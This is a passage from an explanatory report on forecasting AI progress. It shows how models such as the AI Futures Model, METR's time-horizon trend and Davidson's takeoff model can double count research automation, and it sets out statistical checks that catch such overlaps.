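If AI help caused most of the second speed-up, its future depends on how strong the feedback is, meaning how much a given improvement in AI models speeds up further improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR and seven other economists, works through simple models of this feedback. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) attributes much of the confusion about recursive self-improvement to differing uses of the term. Some people reserve it for an AI that builds its successor without any human help, which has not happened. A weaker form of feedback exists as soon as AI help makes the next model arrive earlier.

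One year of faster progress can't show how strong that feedback is. A useful AI assistant may have doubled the companies' pace once, or each better model may raise the pace again. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme pointed out that both readings fit METR's data. A one-time doubling would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in 2027, while a feedback loop would bring four to five, according to the AI Futures Project's model.

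METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop the pace from rising over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Forecasters also can't judge the strength of the feedback loop from the lack of a known bottleneck. They need to see whether the pace keeps rising as models improve while compute grows at a steady rate.

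A forecast that starts from the 2026 trend already includes today's AI help, whether the faster progress was a one-time jump or a feedback loop. If it was a jump, the forecaster should extend the trend and add nothing for automation, but if it was a loop, the forecaster should add further acceleration only for growth in AI's help beyond today's level.

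## How can a model be tested for overlap?

The most useful checks are tracing each parameter to the data behind it and comparing the combined model with past progress. Forecasters more often remove one term and see how far the forecast date moves. This shows how much the forecast depends on that term, but not whether the model counts its effect twice.

The earlier example of ten doublings is simple enough to try every check on. Each past doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before. A forecaster who counted that speedup twice, once in the trend and once as automation, predicted that ten doublings would take 23.1 months instead of 32.6.

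### List the data behind every parameter

| Parameter | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon | 2 hours | Benchmark results for the latest model |
| Required horizon | 2,000 hours | Judgement |
| Next doubling time | 5 months | Recent doublings on the chart |
| Bend in the trend | Each doubling needs 0.9 times as much effective compute as the last | Shrinking doubling times on the chart |
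| Automation | Effective compute grows 1.11 times as fast with each doubling | The same shrinking doubling times |

The last two rows have the same source. The next doubling time also comes from the chart, but that is not a problem if the forecaster fits the doubling time and the bend together.

The forecaster can check the list by imagining that an observation turns out to be wrong. If METR corrected its data and the bend in the trend disappeared, this forecaster would have to drop both the bend and the automation term, and the forecast would go from 23.1 months to 50. A forecaster with separate evidence for automation, such as measurements inside AI companies, would drop only the bend and get 32.6 months.

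METR does make such corrections. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a penalty in the curve fitting that had lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. This made the trend too steep, because the weak models are mostly the older ones. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds Tom Cunningham's concern that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of longer tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

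An error of this kind distorts a forecast more when two parameters depend on the same factor. Suppose the true factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9. With the correct value, a forecast that uses the factor once goes from 32.6 months to 40.1, which is 23% longer. A forecast that uses it twice goes from 23.1 months to 32.9, which is 42% longer.

The list should also include the forecaster's judgement. A forecaster who studied the chart before guessing how fast automation will grow probably used it to make that guess, even if the write-up doesn't mention it.

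### Check the horizontal axis

A bend fitted in calendar time already contains whatever automation did during the period. A bend fitted in effective compute need not. The two are related by

d = r × g

where r is the length of a doubling in months relative to the one before, and g is the growth rate of effective compute relative to the previous doubling. In the example r is 0.9, but the chart doesn't show g. The table gives the effective compute that each past doubling needed, in powers of ten, under two assumptions about its growth.

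| Past doubling | Months | Compute needed, if growth was steady at 13-fold a year | Compute needed, if growth rose from 8-fold to 10-fold to 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 6.9 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Second from last | 6.2 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Last | 5.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The value of d is 0.9 if growth is steady and 1 if growth is accelerating, in which case the trend has no bend. A forecaster who reads 0.9 off a chart with dates on its axis and enters it as d has assumed steady growth, perhaps without noticing. If the forecaster's model also has automation speeding up effective compute from the start of the period, its two terms contradict each other.

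g is hard to measure because nobody observes effective compute directly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the software part from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It fitted an equation in which efficiency grows exponentially with the publication date, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

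But here too, progress may depend on compute rather than time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks of two designs, the transformer behind today's language models and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Developers' compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year, so much of the apparent progress over time may result from larger budgets.

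A forecaster who multiplies all the measured growth in software efficiency by an uplift of 2 also doubles the part that came from bigger budgets, which AI help with research does not speed up. The size of that part at today's scale is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with at most 29 million parameters, so their results for large models are extrapolations.

### Check how much AI help the baseline contains

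A model's uplift should be relative to the AI help people were already using when the trend was measured. Suppose uplift averaged 1.2 during the measurement, is now 1.3, stays there, and speeds up all progress. The example's 32.6 months should then be divided by 1.3/1.2, which gives 30.1 months. A forecaster who divides by the full 1.3 gets 25.1 months, five months too short.

An easy way to find this error is to run the model at a date in the middle of the measurement period, using the uplift at that date. The model should return the measured doubling time of five months, but the faulty version returns 4.2 months.

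Software efficiency is also measured relative to something, in this case a reference algorithm. If a developer uses the same transformer recipe every year but with more compute, its algorithms keep improving relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but don't improve at all relative to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another. So an efficiency growth rate from one paper and a compute growth rate from another can both include the same increase in compute, even if both papers are right.

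### Switch the drivers off

An ablation of two drivers takes four runs. For the example, they give these forecasts in months:

| | Automation off | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| **No bend in the trend** | 50 | 32.6 |
| **Bend in the trend** | 32.6 | 23.1 |

The model would produce these same numbers whether both drivers are real or one is a copy of the other, because the equations are the same in both cases. Johnson's run without automation was still useful because it showed that the shrinking doublings limited the date almost regardless of the other inputs.

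The two drivers together save 26.9 months, while their separate savings add up to 34.9. This gap doesn't show that they overlap, because, as explained earlier, such a gap also appears when both drivers are real. It also depends on the unit. Either driver alone shortens the tenth doubling from five months to 1.9, a factor of 0.39. Together they shorten it to 0.75 months, a factor of 0.15, which is 0.39 squared, so there is no gap when the effects are measured as factors.

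A similar gap can be informative when it comes from an experiment. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute various improvements to language models save individually. The individual gains multiply to 21.7, but a network with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM they started from. Some of these improvements evidently make others less valuable, so anyone who multiplied published gains would have overestimated the total. Gundlach and colleagues found this by training the combined network, whereas a forecaster who switches on two terms in a simulation learns only what the equations imply.

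An ablation measures how far a term moves the forecast date. The LessWrong post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 in the AI Futures Model moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. That is a good reason to examine the evidence for d closely, but it is not evidence that d duplicates another term.

A parameter's small effect on a forecast can also mislead. When Kwa varied the parameters of his model one at a time, the relative importance of labour and compute for research hardly affected the date. He writes in the note for METR that the weighting makes little difference because both grow quickly in the model, labour through automation and compute through investment. It would make a large difference if one of them stopped growing.

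### Dividing the savings between the drivers

The number of months automation saves depends on whether the forecaster adds it before or after the bend, and neither order is the right one. In the example, automation saves 17.4 months if the forecaster adds it first and 9.5 months if the bend is already there.

The usual solution is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. It averages a driver's contribution over every order in which the drivers could be added:

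½ × 17.4 + ½ × 9.5 = 13.4 months

The bend in the trend also gets 13.4 months, so the two shares add up to the full 26.9. With three drivers, there are six orders to average over.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this method in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and attributed between 25% and 70% of the improvement in image classification to better algorithms, depending on which models they compared. Ho and colleagues used it for language models because the effects in their equation aren't additive. They attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to compute.

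Shapley values resolve the dispute over order but take the model as given. If automation in the example is a copy of the bend, its true contribution is zero, but the method still credits it with 13.4 months. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) mentions two related limits that apply when a model's inputs are correlated. The method can't separate the effect of an interaction between inputs from the effect of their correlation, and it may credit an input that has no effect on the result.

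Sobol indices are another common tool in sensitivity analysis, the branch of statistics that traces uncertainty in a result to uncertainty in its inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) defines a first-order index as the share of the result's variance that one input explains alone. Further indices cover interactions. If the forecaster gives each driver an even chance of being real and switches them on and off independently, the bend explains 48% of the variance in the date, automation explains another 48%, and their interaction explains 4%. The model then appears to have two equally important and nearly separate drivers, and it would appear that way even if they were the same driver.

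Drawing the two drivers independently is a mistake if both rest on the same bend in the chart, because both disappear if that bend turns out to be a measurement error. The forecast is then 23.1 months if the bend is real and 50 if it isn't, and its standard deviation is 13.4 months instead of the 9.7 that independent draws give. Using one observation twice therefore makes a forecast too early and understates its uncertainty. Sobol indices don't help here, because they can be read as shares of variance only when the inputs are independent.

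*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) describes Shapley-Owen effects, a measure of interaction that researchers use to study whether inputs reinforce or weaken each other. In the example, the interaction is the 26.9 months saved together minus the 34.9 saved separately, or −8 months. This is the same gap as before, and it disappears if the forecaster measures the logarithm of a doubling time instead of the date, so a negative value does not necessarily indicate overlap.

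### Run the model backward

A backcast compares the model with past data. In the example's combined model, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. If both drivers were at full strength in the past, past doublings should have shortened by the same ratio.

| | Last doubling | Second from last | Third from last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.6 months | 6.2 | 6.9 | 18.6 |
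| Bend counted once | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 18.6 |
| Bend counted twice | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 23.2 |

Counting the bend twice makes the model's progress too slow in the past and too fast in the future. In the model, getting from a 15-minute horizon to two hours takes 23.2 months, compared with 18.6 months in the real trend.

This mismatch would be hard to see in real data. Eighteen and a half months ago, the horizon in the example was 15 minutes, while the combined model implies about 21 minutes, which is 1.4 times as long. According to METR, the error bars on a single AI model's horizon have typically been a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat smaller for comparisons between AI models. Six doublings back, or 44 months ago, the mismatch is a factor of 2.5.

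But a long history also causes problems, because METR measured its oldest models on a separate set of very short tasks. For this reason, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives substantially less weight to results from before GPT-3.5. It also says it is wrong to claim a two-second horizon for GPT-3, which intuitively should have a horizon of zero.

This test cannot check a driver that has only just started. If automation had no effect until today, the combined model reproduces every past doubling, whatever it assumes about automation from now on. The repaired AI 2027 model came close to this case. Its uplift could fall by only 0.1 when the simulation ran backward, so a good fit to old horizons was almost no evidence about the rise to 8.5. Kwa thinks a backtest of his own model is probably not feasible because there was so little automation before 2025.

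A forecaster can also hide an overlap this way without meaning to. The forecaster in the example could assume that automation starts today but still estimate the strength of its effect from the past bend. The backcast would then be perfect, and the forecast would still be 23.1 months. The overlap would be visible only in the list of data, which would show that both terms were estimated from the chart.

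If a driver is recent, forecasters can instead write down what each version predicts and wait. After 19 months, the version with both drivers reaches its sixth doubling, a horizon of 128 hours, while the version with one bend reaches about 45 hours. That gap would probably be visible, but if the faster version was right, most of the forecast period would already be over.

### Fit both drivers together

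Instead of choosing the two strengths separately, the forecaster can estimate them together from the same data. Let a be the factor by which automation shortens each doubling. The past doublings in the example then require only that

d × a = 0.9

The (d, a) pairs (0.9, 1), (0.95, 0.947), (1, 0.9) and (1.05, 0.857) all fit the past perfectly. In the last pair, tasks get harder to master as they get longer, but automation more than makes up for it. If the quality of the fit is plotted as height over d and a, these pairs form a level ridge instead of a single peak.

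The double-counting forecaster's pair, 0.9 and 0.9, isn't on the ridge, so joint fitting rules out that mistake even though it can't determine how to divide the bend between the two drivers. As long as both drivers continue as before, every pair on the ridge gives the same 32.6 months.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Here the product of d and a is identifiable, but neither d nor a is identifiable separately. To check for this problem in a more complicated model, the forecaster can fix d at several values, refit everything else each time, and compare the fits. If they are about equally good, the data can't determine d. A Bayesian analysis will still return a best estimate, but that estimate will come from the forecaster's prior assumptions. The forecaster can detect this by checking whether a parameter's distribution hardly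 changes after the data are included, as with the date of an infinite horizon in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

Economists have long had this problem with learning curves, which relate a product's cost to producers' experience making it. Costs fall as producers gain experience, but also because technology improves for unrelated reasons. Suppose experience grows 20% a year and costs fall 6% a year. Experience might account for two of the six percentage points and outside progress for four, or the reverse. A model that omits outside progress attributes all six to experience. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, calls this a "fundamental statistical identification problem" and shows that it generally makes the estimated effect of experience too large.

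Research automation is a feedback loop of the same kind, so a forecaster who fits it to recent progress and leaves out other causes will overestimate the loop's strength.

In research on learning curves, data from the Second World War could separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Normally, lower prices increase demand, so production rises over time. But American military orders depended on the war, and production rose and then fell, as INET Oxford, an economics institute, explains in a seminar announcement. Experience and time were therefore only weakly correlated. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that the two had contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

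A ridge much like the one in the example has also appeared in AI research. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of their equation. In the one they preferred, better algorithms multiply effective compute, which corresponds to the growth term. In three others, the benefit of extra scale can change, which is closer to a bend in the trend. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in results held back for testing, and the others typically explained between 88% and 91%. Ho and colleagues also note that better algorithms and more compute tended to arrive together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues later varied scale and design independently in experiments. They found that the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the benefit of scale, but most later improvements to the transformer did not.

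### Add a measurement that moves only one driver

Forecasters of time horizons can look for data that depend on one driver and not the other. One option is a benchmark that should not bend, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index if the AI Futures Project is right about it. The points gained per month on that benchmark show how fast effective compute is growing. In the example, a steady monthly gain would mean that g is 1 and the trend accounts for the whole bend. If the monthly gain rose by 11% with each doubling, the faster growth in effective compute would account for the whole bend instead.

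This test requires very precise data. If the gain rises by 5% per doubling, plus or minus five percentage points, then d could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.99, which covers nearly the whole range between the two explanations.

An uplift trial tests automation more directly, and even a rough one can help. The doubling time in the example fell from 6.9 months to 5, so progress became 1.37 times as fast. Suppose a trial shows that uplift is still no higher than 1.1. Even if automation speeds up all progress by that much, it explains at most 30% of the acceleration. If effective compute didn't speed up for other reasons, d must then be between 0.90 and 0.93.

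The trial has to measure people's work, though. Kwa lists several ways to find out how quickly AI progress turns into automation, including repeated uplift studies, comparisons of older and newer models, and counts of what gets automated each year. He also suggests guessing how long research tasks are and using time horizons to work out which ones AI can do. That may be the easiest method, but it would set the automation term from METR's chart again. METR's *Time horizon limitations* warns that the conversion is difficult because it depends on how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves. It suggests screen recordings or logs from coding tools as sources of data.

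### What the tests can't show

| Test | What remains unknown after it |
|---|---|
| List of data | Whether two terms with separate data describe the same process |
| Horizontal axis | Whether effective compute sped up because of automation, money or staff |
| Baseline | How much AI help the trend contained, if nobody measured it at the time |
| Ablation and Shapley values | Whether a driver exists outside the model |
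| Backcast | Whether a driver that has just started has the right strength |
| Joint fit | How to divide the bend, unless another measurement is available |

The first gap is the hardest to close because no calculation can do it. The forecaster has to write down what work each term covers and compare the descriptions.

The tests are also better at finding a driver that is counted twice than one that is missing. If a forecaster leaves out a driver that starts today, the list of data will still show no overlap and the backcast will still match past progress.

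## How does the AI Futures Model separate the sources of acceleration?

In the AI Futures Model, the two main sources of acceleration affect different quantities. The bend in the time horizon trend determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and research automation determines how soon developers have that much. The two terms therefore describe different processes, but the group's calibration of them has overlapped. Until August 2026, the model counted some AI help twice through the baseline, and METR's chart still influences both terms.

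The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 timelines model. The older model also separated the distance to the milestone from the pace of progress, but it represented the pace crudely as a single uplift that rose along a fixed curve. The new model calculates the pace from labour, compute and the difficulty of finding further improvements.

### From labour to effective compute

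The equations here follow a summary in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which a reader wrote after going through the model with its builders. They begin with coding, which the model divides into a continuous range of tasks. The labour that goes into task i is

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ·Aᵢ

where Hᵢ is the work of human coders, Aᵢ is the compute that the company spends on AI coders for that task, and ηᵢ is how much labour each unit of this compute provides. ηᵢ is zero until effective compute reaches the level at which AI can do the task, and it keeps growing after that. Total coding labour is

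L = (∫ Gᵢ^(−2) di)^(−1/2)

Because of the negative exponents, the tasks with the least labour hold back the total. Coding labour then combines with K, the compute available for experiments, to give experiment throughput:

X = (w·K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w)·L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The weight w determines how much a shortage of compute limits research. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 make extra compute and extra coders less than proportionally useful, so quadrupling the coding labour counts only as a doubling. Three short equations complete the chain:

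R = T·X

S'/S = R·S^(−β)

E = C·S

R is research effort, and T is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. S is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is effective compute. S'/S is the growth rate of software efficiency, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. As E rises, AI can do more of the coding tasks and its research taste improves. Both raise R, which in turn raises E further.

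A rough calculation shows how much of the gain from automating coding fails to speed up research. It assumes that AI labour on automated tasks is unlimited, human coders move to the remaining tasks, and experiment compute and taste stay the same. The model's 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is wide, from 2-fold to 201-fold, so the table uses a value near the middle, 20-fold.

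| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 2.9 times |

Kwa's much simpler formula, with α at 0.25, gives 1.19 and 1.78 for research effort in the first two rows, nearly the same as the AI Futures Model. In both models, a company can automate most of its coding and still do less than twice as much research as before, because it has no more chips for experiments.

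The model treats research taste as a separate way for AI to help research. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI systems replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains. This average rises slowly at first, when AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and much faster once AI is better than most of them. Taste therefore has little effect in many runs on when an Automated Coder arrives, but it dominates what happens afterwards.

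### A permanent doubling of research effort

The equation for software efficiency also changes what a given uplift means. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that software efficiency has been tripling every year. Since improvements keep getting harder to find, research effort must have been growing too, by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) a year. Suppose that AI help then permanently doubles research effort, on top of that growth.

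At first, the growth rate of software efficiency doubles, from threefold to ninefold a year. But the company then uses up the easier improvements sooner, so growth falls back towards threefold. Efficiency ends up 2^(1/β) times, or four times, as high as it would have been without AI help. At threefold growth a year, that gain equals ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3, years of progress.

The AI 2027 model had no such effect. It implicitly assumed that a permanent uplift of 2 would double the growth rate forever.

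| Time since the doubling | Growth per year, with diminishing returns | Lead gained, with diminishing returns | Lead gained, older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7-fold | 0.6 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 3.7-fold | 0.9 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 3.1-fold | 1.2 years | 5 years |
| Eventually | 3-fold | 1.3 years | No limit |

With diminishing returns, AI help makes growth permanently faster only if the help keeps increasing. For example, if the boost AI gives to research effort doubled every year, software efficiency would grow 12-fold a year instead of threefold. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large the uplift is and how fast it is rising.

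The value of 0.5 is only an example. The group's median for β appears to be 0.315, which it uses in a footnote on what happens after full automation to calculate 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1). With that value, a permanent doubling of effort would eventually make software about nine times as efficient, equivalent to two years of threefold annual growth, but the gain would take longer to arrive than with 0.5.

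The 0.248 appears to be the number of doublings in research taste for each doubling of effective compute. If only taste improved, with no extra chips or coders, this number would have to exceed β for progress to speed up by itself. It does so in 38% of the model's runs, but not at the median, where each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer than the one before.

### The bend sets the distance

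None of these equations contains the time horizon. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, explains in the discussion of the post that the horizon is used only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model first simulates how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research. It uses this "human-only" history to replace the release dates on METR's chart with effective compute, then extends the resulting trend to the required horizon.

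The parameter d sets how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs relative to the one before. For example, if the next doubling needs 0.40 powers of ten in effective compute and the milestone is 12 doublings away, an exponential trend (d = 1) needs 4.8 powers of ten. At the group's median d of 0.92, the total is 3.2. In a note for METR, Kwa objects that changing d alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d.

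The model then uses this total to set the automation curve, which gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve has to reach 100% at the effective compute of an Automated Coder, and the model sets another point to match today's coding uplift. The evidence for today's uplift comes from outside METR's chart, but how fast automation approaches 100% still depends on the chart.

A lower d therefore shortens the distance to the milestone and squeezes the automation curve into that shorter distance. In the example, the halfway point is 2.4 powers of ten away with d = 1 and 1.6 with d = 0.92. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, developers reach it after 2.2 years with d = 1 and 1.4 years with d = 0.92.

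If long tasks really do become easier relative to short ones, the forecast should include both effects, because AI could then take over coding at a lower level of effective compute. Including both does not double count causes. But an error in the estimate of d affects both the distance and the pace. A bend in the trend caused by AI-assisted research, or by an error in METR's task timings, would bring the forecast date forward in both ways.

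### AI help hidden in the baseline

The human-only history also created an overlap. To convert METR's trend into effective compute, the model assumed that people alone would currently make progress as fast as people with AI do. This was a reasonable shortcut while AI help was negligible. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the assumption was becoming less accurate and replaced it, listing the change among "various minor code changes".

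Suppose METR measures that the horizon doubles every four months, and effective compute would grow 13-fold a year without AI help. The old code would calculate that each doubling needs 0.37 orders of magnitude of effective compute. But if AI help makes software efficiency grow 20% faster on a log scale, effective compute actually grows 18-fold a year, and each doubling needs 0.42 orders of magnitude. The old code divided 0.37 by the faster growth rate, so it got a doubling time of about 3.6 months instead of four. Over ten doublings, this error makes the forecast four and a half months too early.

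This is double counting through the baseline, and running the model at the time of the measurement would have revealed it. Including AI help in the calculation of today's effective compute growth removes the double counting.

A forecaster can use the correct present growth rate and still get d wrong, though, because d depends on how growth changed over time. Suppose each of the past five doublings took 8% less time than the one before. If effective compute grew steadily, d is 0.92. If AI help gradually raised its growth rate by 10% over those five doublings, d is about 0.94, and the next ten doublings need roughly 8% more effective compute than a forecaster using 0.92 would predict.

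An error of that size is small compared with the disagreements over d. But if AI help made effective compute grow 70% faster over those five doublings, which is close to what METR's assessment implies for Anthropic by autumn 2026, d would be 1.02 and the trend would have no upward bend. The group's 0.92 predates most of that help and rests largely on Lifland's judgement of how difficulty changes with task length. Anyone who refits d to horizons measured in 2026 will have to correct for AI help over the whole period, or they could count most of the effect of automation as part of the bend.

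### Parameters that rise and fall together

The group correlated the parameters for AI's progress in coding and in research taste, so runs that reach milestones early tend to progress faster afterwards. In 17% of all runs, successive doublings of uplift driven by taste alone would shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Among runs that reach a Superhuman Coder in 2027, the figure is 35%.

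Part of this connection would exist without the correlation, because some parameters strengthen automation both before and after the milestone. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is right. If coding automation takes a long time, companies will have built up far more compute by then, so he thinks progress afterward could be extremely fast.

A correlation between skills reflects a common cause, such as a training method that improves both. Shared evidence can also justify a correlation, as when d and the strength of automation are both estimated from the recent speed-up in METR's data. But if the speed-up is well measured and a forecaster is only unsure how to divide it between the bend set by d and automation, the estimated strengths of the two should vary in opposite directions, because attributing more of the speed-up to the bend leaves less to attribute to automation.

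### Why the date moved by five years

The group ran both models with Lifland's median parameters to see when each would reach a Superhuman Coder. The AI 2027 model gave January 2027 if each doubling takes less time than the last, and September 2028 if doubling times stay constant. The new model gave December 2031. Its median d is below 1, which means its doublings also get shorter, so the group compared it with the January date and found a difference of about five years.

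| Change | Later by about |
|---|---|
| Weaker research automation before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The two years attributed to automation reflect both diminishing returns and lower uplift from AI systems short of the milestone. About half of the reduction in uplift came from fixing the interpolation bug in the older code, and the rest came from a less optimistic view of what those systems could contribute. Slower growth in 80% horizons than Lifland had expected accounts for 0.6 years of the one year attributed to new parameters.

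Both models contain a superexponential trend and research automation. The forecast moved five years later mainly because the group made the automation weaker, and none of that change came from removing the superexponential trend. The later date therefore doesn't confirm that the older model counted one process twice.

The division into years shouldn't be taken too literally either, because it can depend on the order in which the changes were made. In the AI 2027 model, switching automation off added 20 months when each doubling was shorter than the last, and 37 months when all doublings took the same time. If the group had made the changes in a different order, weaker automation could account for noticeably more or less than two of the five years.

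### Three revisions in 2026

The group has since revised its forecasts three times. These are the medians for an Automated Coder from the first two revisions, including each forecaster's adjustments for factors outside the model.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

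The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecasts in April because of new data. It switched to METR's new task set and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters lowered their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

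At a constant rate, the shorter doubling time cuts 15 months from the time needed for ten doublings. The lower requirement removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Although these figures leave out the bend and automation, the shorter doubling time seems to have mattered more than the lower requirement.

Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes. Its measured horizon supported a faster trend, and its impressiveness led Kokotajlo to lower the horizon he thought was required. Using the model for both changes is legitimate if it was more useful than he had expected from a system with its horizon, because this is evidence about how useful a system with a given horizon is. If he was impressed mainly by how long its horizon was, he used one observation twice.

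The April revision also made the baseline problem worse, because AI had helped more in developing the latest models, but the code was still written as if people alone produced the current pace of progress.

The August revision corrected this. It also added ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from coding uplift and from company revenue, so the result no longer depends only on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of an Automated Coder was January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029. Correcting the baseline should by itself have made the dates later, so other changes must have outweighed it.

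Another change in August affected the feedback loop. Previously, every gain in software efficiency made AI more capable immediately. The model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so a better method improves capability only after the company has trained a system with it. This makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. After seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI research taste improves, which makes such progress more likely. The group also clarified that its dates assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

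Less than three months later, the model turned out to have badly underestimated automation. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November 2026. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

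One method keeps the August model and discards every run that doesn't show a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI in November 2026. Among the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. If the runs must also show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the median is later, because runs that pass only the November test typically have automation growing faster than the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

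This filtering selects runs in which automation is already strong, and automation continues from there, so it does not count METR's estimate twice. Another of the group's methods assumes that research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. It doesn't count the AI help twice either, because the recent rate already includes that help and the forecaster adds no further speedup.

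The February date is also weak because it depends on a factor that METR calls substantially uncertain and that describes only one company. It comes from the few runs in which the model was right about November, possibly for the wrong reason. In the median of these runs, AI already matched the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. If they respond by making automation stronger in the model, they will also have to recalculate how much effective compute each recent doubling of the horizon required. More AI help would mean that effective compute grew faster than they had thought, so each of those doublings needed more of it.

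## Can several feedback loops be combined without overlap?

Forecasters can combine several feedback loops without overlap if they count each gain only once. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, helping to produce more chips, and earning money that companies spend on compute. These are different processes, and together they can accelerate even if each would slow down by itself. Overlaps come mainly from calibrating the model to past trends. Past growth in compute already includes compute bought with money that AI earned, and past growth in software efficiency already includes the effects of more researchers and more compute.

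### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

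On a log scale, the growth rates of the three factors add up, so the forecaster has to assign each improvement to only one of them. Published figures for the growth of training compute already include both better chips and higher spending. Suppose training compute grows 2.6-fold a year while chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. Spending then grows about 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who starts from 2.6 and multiplies by 1.4 for better chips gets 3.6, counting the better chips twice.

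The model builds its feedback loops from three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and AI can do a rising share of the tasks. The results of one time step determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next. If AI makes the economy richer, for example, the extra money affects research only after someone has invested it.

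Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% automation takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. In a simple calculation with human investment alone, this took about eight years. In the full model, it took 12 years without AI automation, because that model includes more bottlenecks, and five years with automation, a saving of seven years. Comparing the full model's five years with the simple calculation's eight would give a saving of only three years, because the extra bottlenecks offset part of the effect of automation. The seven-year saving combines AI's help with software, hardware and the wider economy, so it doesn't show how much any single loop contributes.

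Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts more emphasis on the economy. Its first part turns investment into effective compute, its second turns effective compute into automated work, and its third turns that work into economic output, some of which goes back into AI. If H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware provides and S is software efficiency, a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H·S). Software efficiency improves according to

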